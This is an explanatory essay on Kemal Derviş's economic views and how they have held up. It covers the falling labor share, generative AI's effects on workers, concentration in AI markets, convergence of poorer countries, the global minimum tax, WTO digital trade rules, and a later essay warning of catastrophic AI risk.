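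Housing distorts the labor share in a different way. National accounts treat homeowners as landlords who pay rent to themselves, and almost none of that rent is pay for work. When rents rise, the labor share of the whole economy can fall without any change inside firms. Germán Gutiérrez and Sophie Piton tried to remove both housing and self-employment from the figures for companies. They found the labor share had been stable in every major economy they studied except the United States.

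Derviş and Qureshi described a falling labor share across the OECD, but labor shares in Europe did not fall as they did in America. This is a serious difficulty for their account. Europeans use the same phones and search engines as Americans, so if digital technology alone were responsible, labor shares should have fallen in both places. American policy may explain the difference, or it may be the location of the superstar firms, since many of the largest are American and book much of their profit at home.

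The measured fall in the labor share may reflect a change in how statisticians count intangible capital, such as software. Suppose a company has value added of $100 and pays $65 in wages, including $5 to programmers who write software for its own use. Its labor share is 65 percent. If statisticians start counting that software as a $5 investment, value added rises to $105 and the labor share falls to 62 percent, although nobody's pay has changed. Dongya Koh, Raül Santaeulàlia-Llopis and Yu Zheng found in 2020 that this accounting change explained the entire measured decline in the American labor share. Yet the software is a real asset, and its future earnings will go mostly to the company's owners. The effect on inequality depends on who eventually receives those earnings, including any that employees collect through company stock.

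The labor share has continued to decline on the official measure, which covers businesses outside farming. It was 52.8 percent in the second quarter of 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Labor share at its lowest level, 52.8 percent, in second quarter 2026*. That is the lowest figure since the series began in 1947, down from 63.9 percent in early 2000, as Crosby (2026) noted in *A new low for American workers*. Corporate profits rose by $400.9 billion in the same quarter. Real hourly compensation fell by 0.1 percent over the year to that quarter, the Bureau of Labor Statistics (2026) reported.

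AI does not explain most of this fall. *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low* (Phillips, 2026) shows that the share had mostly stayed between 54 and 57 percent since 2010, so most of the drop from 2000 came long before ChatGPT. Main Street Independent (2026) gave a figure of 49.6 percent for the following quarter in *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter*, but this does not show a further three-point fall, because it divides pay and benefits by gross domestic income, a broader total than business output.

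### Generative AI and the value of skill

In Derviş and Qureshi's account, digital technology had raised the premium for advanced skills. An early study of generative AI found nearly the opposite within one occupation. For their 2023 working paper *Generative AI at Work*, Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond followed 5,179 customer-support agents whose employer introduced an AI assistant that suggested replies during chats. Agents got access at different times, so the researchers could compare those who had the assistant with those still waiting. Access raised the number of problems an agent resolved per hour by 14 percent on average. Novices and less skilled agents improved by 34 percent, while the most experienced hardly improved.

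If a novice had resolved two problems an hour and an expert three, the assistant would have cut the expert's lead from 50 percent to about 12 percent. The developers had trained it on past conversations, so beginners could use replies that had worked for the best agents. This was the kind of diffusion Derviş thought was too slow, but it happened within a single company.

Workers who produce more may not be paid more, and may even lose their jobs. If each novice resolves 34 percent more problems but customers bring the same number, the employer needs about a quarter fewer novices.

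Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen found signs of such cuts in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, a 2025 paper based on records from ADP, a large American payroll company. Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in the occupations most exposed to AI, such as software development and customer service, fell by 13 percent relative to the least exposed ones. More experienced workers in the exposed occupations saw no such fall. The researchers adjusted for changes that affected a whole firm, so companies cutting all hiring because of high interest rates would not explain the result. Another shock to these occupations could explain it, but the pattern held when the researchers left out technology companies.

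Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard linked surveys of 25,000 Danish workers in 11 occupations exposed to AI to official data on pay and hours. In the first version of their paper, in 2025, they found no significant effect of chatbots on either and could rule out average effects larger than 1 percent. Their data end in 2024, when AI systems still did much less work unsupervised, so the findings are weak evidence about what happened afterward.

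Neither result fits well with Derviş's division between the highly skilled and everyone else. Many young software developers have degrees, and the American data suggest that experience may protect workers more than education does. Payroll records from companies that adopted AI agents at different, known dates would provide much clearer evidence. If senior staff's pay rose while entry-level jobs kept disappearing, AI would be widening inequality even where it made beginners more productive.

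### Who keeps the profits from AI

The cost of building leading AI models favors a small number of firms. Ben Cottier and colleagues estimated in 2024 that the cost of training the most expensive models had grown 2.4-fold a year since 2016, and would pass $1 billion by 2027 if the trend continued. Few companies can risk that much on one product. Unlike ordinary software, a large model uses costly chips and electricity each time it answers, so its marginal cost is well above zero.

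*Open-weight models* have the opposite effect. Their developers publish the numbers a model learned in training, so anyone with suitable computers can run it. Sebastian Raschka's December 2026 article *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* finds that they trail the best closed models by months rather than years. A short lag limits the rent. If a company spends $1 billion on a model and a free equivalent appears after six months, it must earn about $167 million a month above running costs to recover the money by then. With a three-year lead, it would need only about $28 million a month. Customers may still stay with the leader because switching is inconvenient or because the leader has since released something better.

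Open weights do much less to reduce the profits of chipmakers, since a free model still needs chips to run on. Nvidia, the dominant supplier of AI chips, made a profit of $72.9 billion on sales of $130.5 billion in the fiscal year ending in January 2025. The New York Times reported that OpenAI expected to lose about $5 billion on sales of $3.7 billion in 2024. Nvidia, which sold equipment to the model developers, was the clearest superstar firm in that phase of the boom.

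The would-be monopolists in Derviş's 2016 column began by selling at a loss, so OpenAI's losses don't prove that the market for AI models will stay competitive. A better indicator is the markup, meaning the price of a given level of AI ability compared with the cost of running it. If the markup keeps shrinking as open-weight models catch up, customers will get most of the gain. If it rises after weaker developers drop out, AI will have followed the path he feared.

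## Poorer countries, and what Derviş wanted governments to do

### Catching up

Most of the superstar firms Derviş described are based in rich countries, so he also had to consider how digital technology would affect countries that own very few of them. He had followed *convergence*, the narrowing of the gap in income per person between poorer and richer countries, since before he began writing about technology. In *Convergence, Interdependence, and Divergence* (2012), he dated its latest phase to about 1990. Between the early nineteenth century and the middle of the twentieth, average income in the industrial countries rose from three or four times that of the rest of the world to at least twenty times. The ratio then held roughly steady for four decades. After 1990, income per person grew almost three times as fast in emerging and developing economies as in advanced ones.

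Incomes became more unequal within many countries over the same period. The top 1 percent of Americans nearly tripled their share of national income in three decades, to about 20 percent, while millions of people in the poorest countries earned little more than their ancestors had a century before. The gap between the world's richest and poorest people therefore grew even as average incomes converged.

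Small differences in growth greatly affect how quickly poorer countries catch up. If a country's income per person is a fifth of the rich countries' and gains on theirs by 3 percent a year, it reaches two-fifths of their level in about 23 years. At 1.5 percent a year, that takes about 47 years.

In an October 2015 column that the Brookings Institution republished as *Will technology kill convergence?*, Derviş reported that emerging economies had grown three percentage points faster than advanced ones on average over two decades and 4.8 points faster in 2010, but that their lead would probably be only 1.5 points in 2015. He thought the usual explanations were incomplete and suggested automation as another. Companies had moved call centers to low-wage countries to save on labor, but if software handles most of the conversation, the computer can be in New York. Derviş doubted that the damage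 would last. He wrote that imitation is always easier than invention, and that countries without old systems can adopt new ones without having to dismantle anything, as had happened in telecommunications.

He was a little less hopeful in a later Project Syndicate column, *The future of economic convergence*, concluding that new technologies would probably slow convergence but should not stop it. He accepted the argument of Dani Rodrik, a Harvard economist, that poor countries had already done most of the easy copying in manufacturing. But he pointed out that automation can replace scarce skilled labor as well as cheap labor. A country with hardly any radiologists, for instance, could offer far more scans if software read them.

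Rodrik's doubts are mainly about jobs. In *Prospects for global economic convergence under new technologies* (2022), he described evidence from before the pandemic that poorer countries tended to grow faster whatever their policies. Factories had once made such growth easier, because they could employ millions of people with little schooling and import their methods from abroad. Newer machines need fewer such workers. Xinshen Diao, Mia Ellis, Margaret McMillan and Rodrik found in 2021 that large manufacturers in Ethiopia and Tanzania had raised their productivity but added few jobs, while small ones had added jobs without becoming more productive. Copying technology cheaply does not solve this problem, because a clothing factory in Addis Ababa can copy the best foreign machinery and still hire far fewer people than a Korean factory did in 1970.

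Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz were more pessimistic. In a 2021 paper on AI and development, they argued that AI could reverse poorer countries' gains from half a century of trade, because it reduces demand for the labor and natural resources they sell and shifts profits to firms elsewhere. Suppose a country earns $100 million a year by answering calls for foreign companies, and software can then do the work for $40 million. If the country matches that price, it loses $60 million in export income and the foreign companies gain it. If the companies and the call-center workers were in the same country, its government could tax the gain and compensate the workers, but nobody can do that across a border.

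Growth figures so far support Derviş's view. Rodrik noted in 2022 that the World Bank expected developing countries to grow more slowly than rich ones in the years ahead. But in October 2025 the International Monetary Fund (IMF) forecast growth of 4.2 percent that year in emerging and developing economies and 1.6 percent in advanced ones. The gap in growth per person is smaller because poorer countries' populations grow faster. Some countries have also done badly, and the World Bank estimated in January 2026 that about one in four developing economies had a lower income per person than in 2019. AI was too new to have affected these figures much.

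AI use is growing quickly in poorer countries but is still lower than in rich ones. Microsoft estimated, largely from its own usage data, that 24.7 percent of working-age people in the "Global North" used AI tools in the second half of 2025, against 14.1 percent in the "Global South". The gap had widened by 0.8 percentage points in six months. This pattern resembles the lag in use that Diego Comin and Martí Mestieri found for earlier technologies.

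Access to chips is much more unequal. The New York Times reported in June 2025 that Oxford researchers had found data centers specialized for AI in only 32 countries. Other countries can rent computing power from abroad, but the governments of exporting countries may restrict the supply. In January 2025 the Biden administration announced limits on how many advanced chips most countries could buy, and the Trump administration dropped them in May. A country without chips can still use AI to become more productive, so the shortage threatens its share of the profits more than its chance of catching up. The Philippines will be an early test of the fear that Korinek and Stiglitz expressed, because call centers and similar businesses employ more than a million people there.

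### Remedies at home

Within rich countries, Qureshi and Derviş wanted governments to change what people earn in markets, known as predistribution, as well as what they keep after tax. In their overview of the book by Bell and colleagues, they suggested that politicians might win a majority more easily for predistribution than for transfers. That may be optimistic, since a company with monopoly profits will lobby against a competition law as hard as against a tax. But the smaller companies that a competition law lets into the market have reason to support it.

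Qureshi and Derviş wanted regulators to develop new ways of spotting and stopping anticompetitive behavior by digital platforms. Breaking up a platform can destroy part of its value, because each half would have the same fixed costs but half the users. Qureshi and Derviş accepted that scale raises productivity and stressed access to data, which can help rivals compete without breaking up the leading platform. Sharing that data raises a privacy problem, because users gave it to only one company. Regulators can let each user decide whether to move her data, though this helps competition only if enough people move theirs.

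European law has moved closer to this program than American law has. Since March 2024, the European Union's Digital Markets Act has required the largest platforms to let users take their data elsewhere and barred them from unfairly ranking their own services above rivals'. The European Commission fined Apple €500 million and Meta €200 million under the act in April 2025. In the United States, a judge ruled in September 2025 that Google could keep its Chrome browser but had to share some search data with competitors. Two months later, another judge rejected the government's attempt to make Meta sell Instagram and WhatsApp, partly because TikTok now competed with them.

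Qureshi and Derviş wanted narrower patent protection but thought abolishing patents, as the economists Michele Boldrin and David Levine had proposed, was too radical. A drug can be very expensive to develop but cheap to copy, so a company without a patent may never recover its costs. Network effects protect a leading platform even without patents, so the case for narrower patents is stronger in software than in medicine. In his own chapter, Derviş similarly wanted the World Trade Organization (WTO) to build on its intellectual property agreement by giving newcomers more room and entrenched companies less protection.

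Qureshi and Derviş also wanted governments to spend more on basic research. American government spending on research and development had fallen from 1.2 percent of GDP in the early 1980s to half that in 2015, although public research had contributed to the internet and Google's search algorithm. They thought taxpayers should get more of the return when such research makes a company rich. Heavy charges would discourage firms from using public inventions, but a small charge on a very profitable product should do little harm.

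Their advice on training has aged worst. They expected automation to create jobs as well as destroy them, and wanted far more adult education, with German apprenticeships as one model. Many large public retraining schemes have had disappointing results. Programs that prepare people for specific industries with vacancies do better, and Lawrence Katz and colleagues reported in 2022 that several had raised participants' earnings by 14 to 39 percent in the year after training. But even the people who run good programs have to guess which skills will keep their value. Qureshi and Derviş recommended "nonroutine, creative, and higher-level skills", and AI now does a good deal of the work that uses them.

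Portable benefits do not depend on such a guess. France's personal activity account, which they cited, lets workers build up training rights across different jobs. If a driver earns $12,000 a year from each of three apps and each pays an extra 5 percent into her account, she accumulates $1,800 a year, although none of them employs her full time. The apps may recover the money by paying her less, but it may still be worth giving up some pay for savings or insurance that she keeps when she changes apps.

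On taxes, Qureshi and Derviş preferred closing loopholes to sharply raising top rates. They wanted to make better use of wealth taxes, whose effective rate in major economies had fallen from about 0.9 percent in 1970 to 0.5 percent in the early 2010s. They also suggested taxing corporate profits at relatively high rates, because so much of the profit was rent. If a company's most profitable price earns it $15 million in rent, a 50 percent tax on that rent leaves it $7.5 million. No other price would leave it more, so the tax gives it no reason to charge more or produce less. An ordinary corporate tax also falls on the return that investors require, so the argument is weaker if less of the profit is rent than Qureshi and Derviş believed. Companies may also avoid the tax by moving profits abroad.

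### Why national action was not enough

Suppose two countries compete for a company with €100 million of profit, which it splits equally between them if their tax rates are the same. At 25 percent, each collects €12.5 million. If one country cuts its rate to 15 percent, the company moves all its profit there, and that country collects €15 million while the other gets nothing. The other then cuts its rate to 15 percent too, and each collects €7.5 million, which is less than they started with, even though each cut was sensible for the country that made it.

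Qureshi and Derviş compared this kind of tax competition to a prisoner's dilemma. In his own chapter, Derviş cited an estimate that profit shifting and related practices had cost governments about $600 billion in 2013, with a third of the loss outside the OECD. Poorer countries therefore had a large stake in a remedy that rich countries would mostly design.

In 2021 more than 135 countries agreed on a global minimum tax of 15 percent for multinationals with revenue above €750 million, according to the International Bar Association's *Unpicking Pillar Two*. If a group earns €100 million in a country that taxes it at 5 percent, the parent company pays a further €10 million, usually to its home government. The low-tax country can instead collect the €10 million itself, so it gains little by keeping its rate low. Ireland, long a low-tax base for American companies, expects €5 billion from the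 tax in 2027 and €3 billion a year in the longer term, The Irish Times reported in *OECD ‘top-up’ corporate tax to deliver €5bn boost to exchequer next year* (2026).

President Trump withdrew the United States from the deal in January 2025, arguing that other countries should not tax American companies' income. A year later, the 147 countries and jurisdictions in the OECD's tax forum adopted a compromise. It exempts multinationals with American parent companies from top-up taxes on profits they earn in third countries, but each country may still collect the top-up on profits earned within its own borders. Zorka Milin, a campaigner for financial transparency, told the International Bar Association that the compromise "simultaneously waters down and preserves" the minimum tax. It still limits tax competition, but the minimum rate is well below the 26 percent average that Qureshi and Derviş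 recorded for advanced economies in 2015.

A minimum rate does not settle whether a country may tax a digital company that has millions of users there but no office. Countries in the OECD's forum have asked for a plan to continue work on taxing the digital economy, according to Law360's *Countries Want OECD Plan To Tax Digital Economy*. Governments are also negotiating a United Nations tax convention with a separate protocol on cross-border services, including digital ones. Bajpai (2026), in *The UN Global Tax Treaty, Explained*, describes the convention as an attempt to give developing countries more say.

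Derviş saw mergers as another international problem. A merger can raise profits in a company's home country and prices abroad, so the home regulator has some reason to approve it. He wanted common rules on cross-border mergers and cartels, but he thought it unlikely that all WTO members would agree on them because their competition policies differed so much. He proposed agreements among willing countries and closer contact between national regulators. Qureshi and Derviş acknowledged that governments outside such a group may suspect that its rules favor the members' own companies. Derviş wanted trade agreements of this kind to stay open to others, though late joiners would have to accept rules they did not write. He also wanted countries with weaker competition authorities to get help building them.

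### Digital trade rules

Derviş proposed the same approach for digital trade, and in this case governments followed it. He welcomed the decision of about seventy WTO members in December 2017 to start exploratory work on electronic commerce. On 28 March 2026, 66 members covering about 70 percent of world trade adopted interim arrangements to bring the resulting agreement into force among themselves, according to the Australian Department of Foreign Affairs and Trade's *Adoption of the WTO Agreement on E-Commerce with interim arrangements* (2026). The agreement will take effect once 45 of them have formally accepted it. Switzerland is consulting on it until 28 January 2027, according to Ziegler's *WTO* (2026).

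The agreement makes electronic contracts and invoices legally valid, requires laws to protect consumers and personal data, and bans customs duties on electronic transmissions between members. Derviş had also wanted rules that kept data moving freely across borders and that rewarded digital inventions without protecting monopolies. The agreement has neither, so it makes trade cheaper but does little about who dominates it.

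The e-commerce agreement is also not yet part of WTO law, because adding it requires every member's consent. Kanth (2026) reported in *MC14* that the United States did not join, although the first Trump administration had pressed for the talks in 2017. According to Trade β Blog's *US, Brazil join India, Pakistan in querying WTO status of e-commerce deal* (2026), India and Pakistan questioned the participants' right to use WTO staff and institutions, and in July the United States also insisted that this was not a WTO agreement. Derviş had hoped that such deals would mean "moving ahead while others catch up" inside the WTO's rules, but the participants, now 67, have moved ahead outside them.

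WTO members' promise not to charge customs duties on electronic transmissions, which they had all renewed since 1998, lapsed in March. The United States wanted to make it permanent. Brazil and India wanted a shorter extension because they hope to benefit from tariffs, according to Global Trade Review's *Breakaway group of WTO members adopts first global digital trade rules*. A government with a 10 percent tariff collects $2 on a $20 imported DVD but nothing when the customer downloads the film. It could replace that revenue with a sales tax on all downloads, which would treat foreign and local sellers alike. The United States and 18 other members have since promised one another not to charge customs duties on transmissions, Digital Watch reported in *WTO members form duty-free pact after e-commerce moratorium lapses*. The WTO's General Council met in October without reviving the wider promise,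 according to Law360's *WTO General Council Meeting Concludes Without Decisions*.

### Derviş's last views on AI

Sebastian Strauss's essay *WANTED: Disruptive politics for the age of disruption*, in the 2023 memorial volume by Ahmed and colleagues, has a far more alarmed tone than anything in the 2019 program. Strauss based it on his last substantive discussions with Derviş and described its views as "largely Kemal's", though the wording is Strauss's and some of the views presumably are too.

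Strauss wrote that AI and biotechnology could be catastrophic and might even destroy humanity. He thought AI especially dangerous because it has so many uses, newcomers can enter the field easily, and an extra copy costs almost nothing. In his view, humanity had survived the Cold War through luck and the good sense of a few leaders, and could not rely on either again. He called for intrusive controls that the whole world would accept, and for a "revolutionary spirit" willing to question national sovereignty and the limits of private property. He admitted that the world was nowhere near ready for this, and he did not say who would write or enforce the controls. He found some hope in the international climate movement.

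In 2019, by contrast, Derviş wanted to broaden the WTO's mandate, have willing countries negotiate with each other and let global institutions develop over time. He wrote that nobody should be thinking of a world government. Qureshi, writing in the same memorial volume as Strauss, mentioned AI only as a reason to speed up the earlier reforms.

Differences between the problems may explain much of the change. A tax agreement that covers nine-tenths of multinational profits still raises most of the money, but an agreement to contain a dangerous AI system fails if nine developers keep it secure and the tenth publishes it. Strauss called problems like containment "weakest link" problems, and gradual cooperation among willing countries is a poor way to solve them. However, his claim about easy entry is truer of running or modifying an open-weight model than of training a leading one.

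The two programs therefore conflict over the spread of technology. In the economic work, diffusion was the remedy, because weaker firms and poorer countries could catch up only if they got the best technology, whereas Strauss's essay treats the spread of AI as the danger. A government that accepted both arguments would have to decide which AI systems anyone may copy and which almost nobody may, and neither Derviş in 2019 nor Strauss in 2023 explained how to decide.
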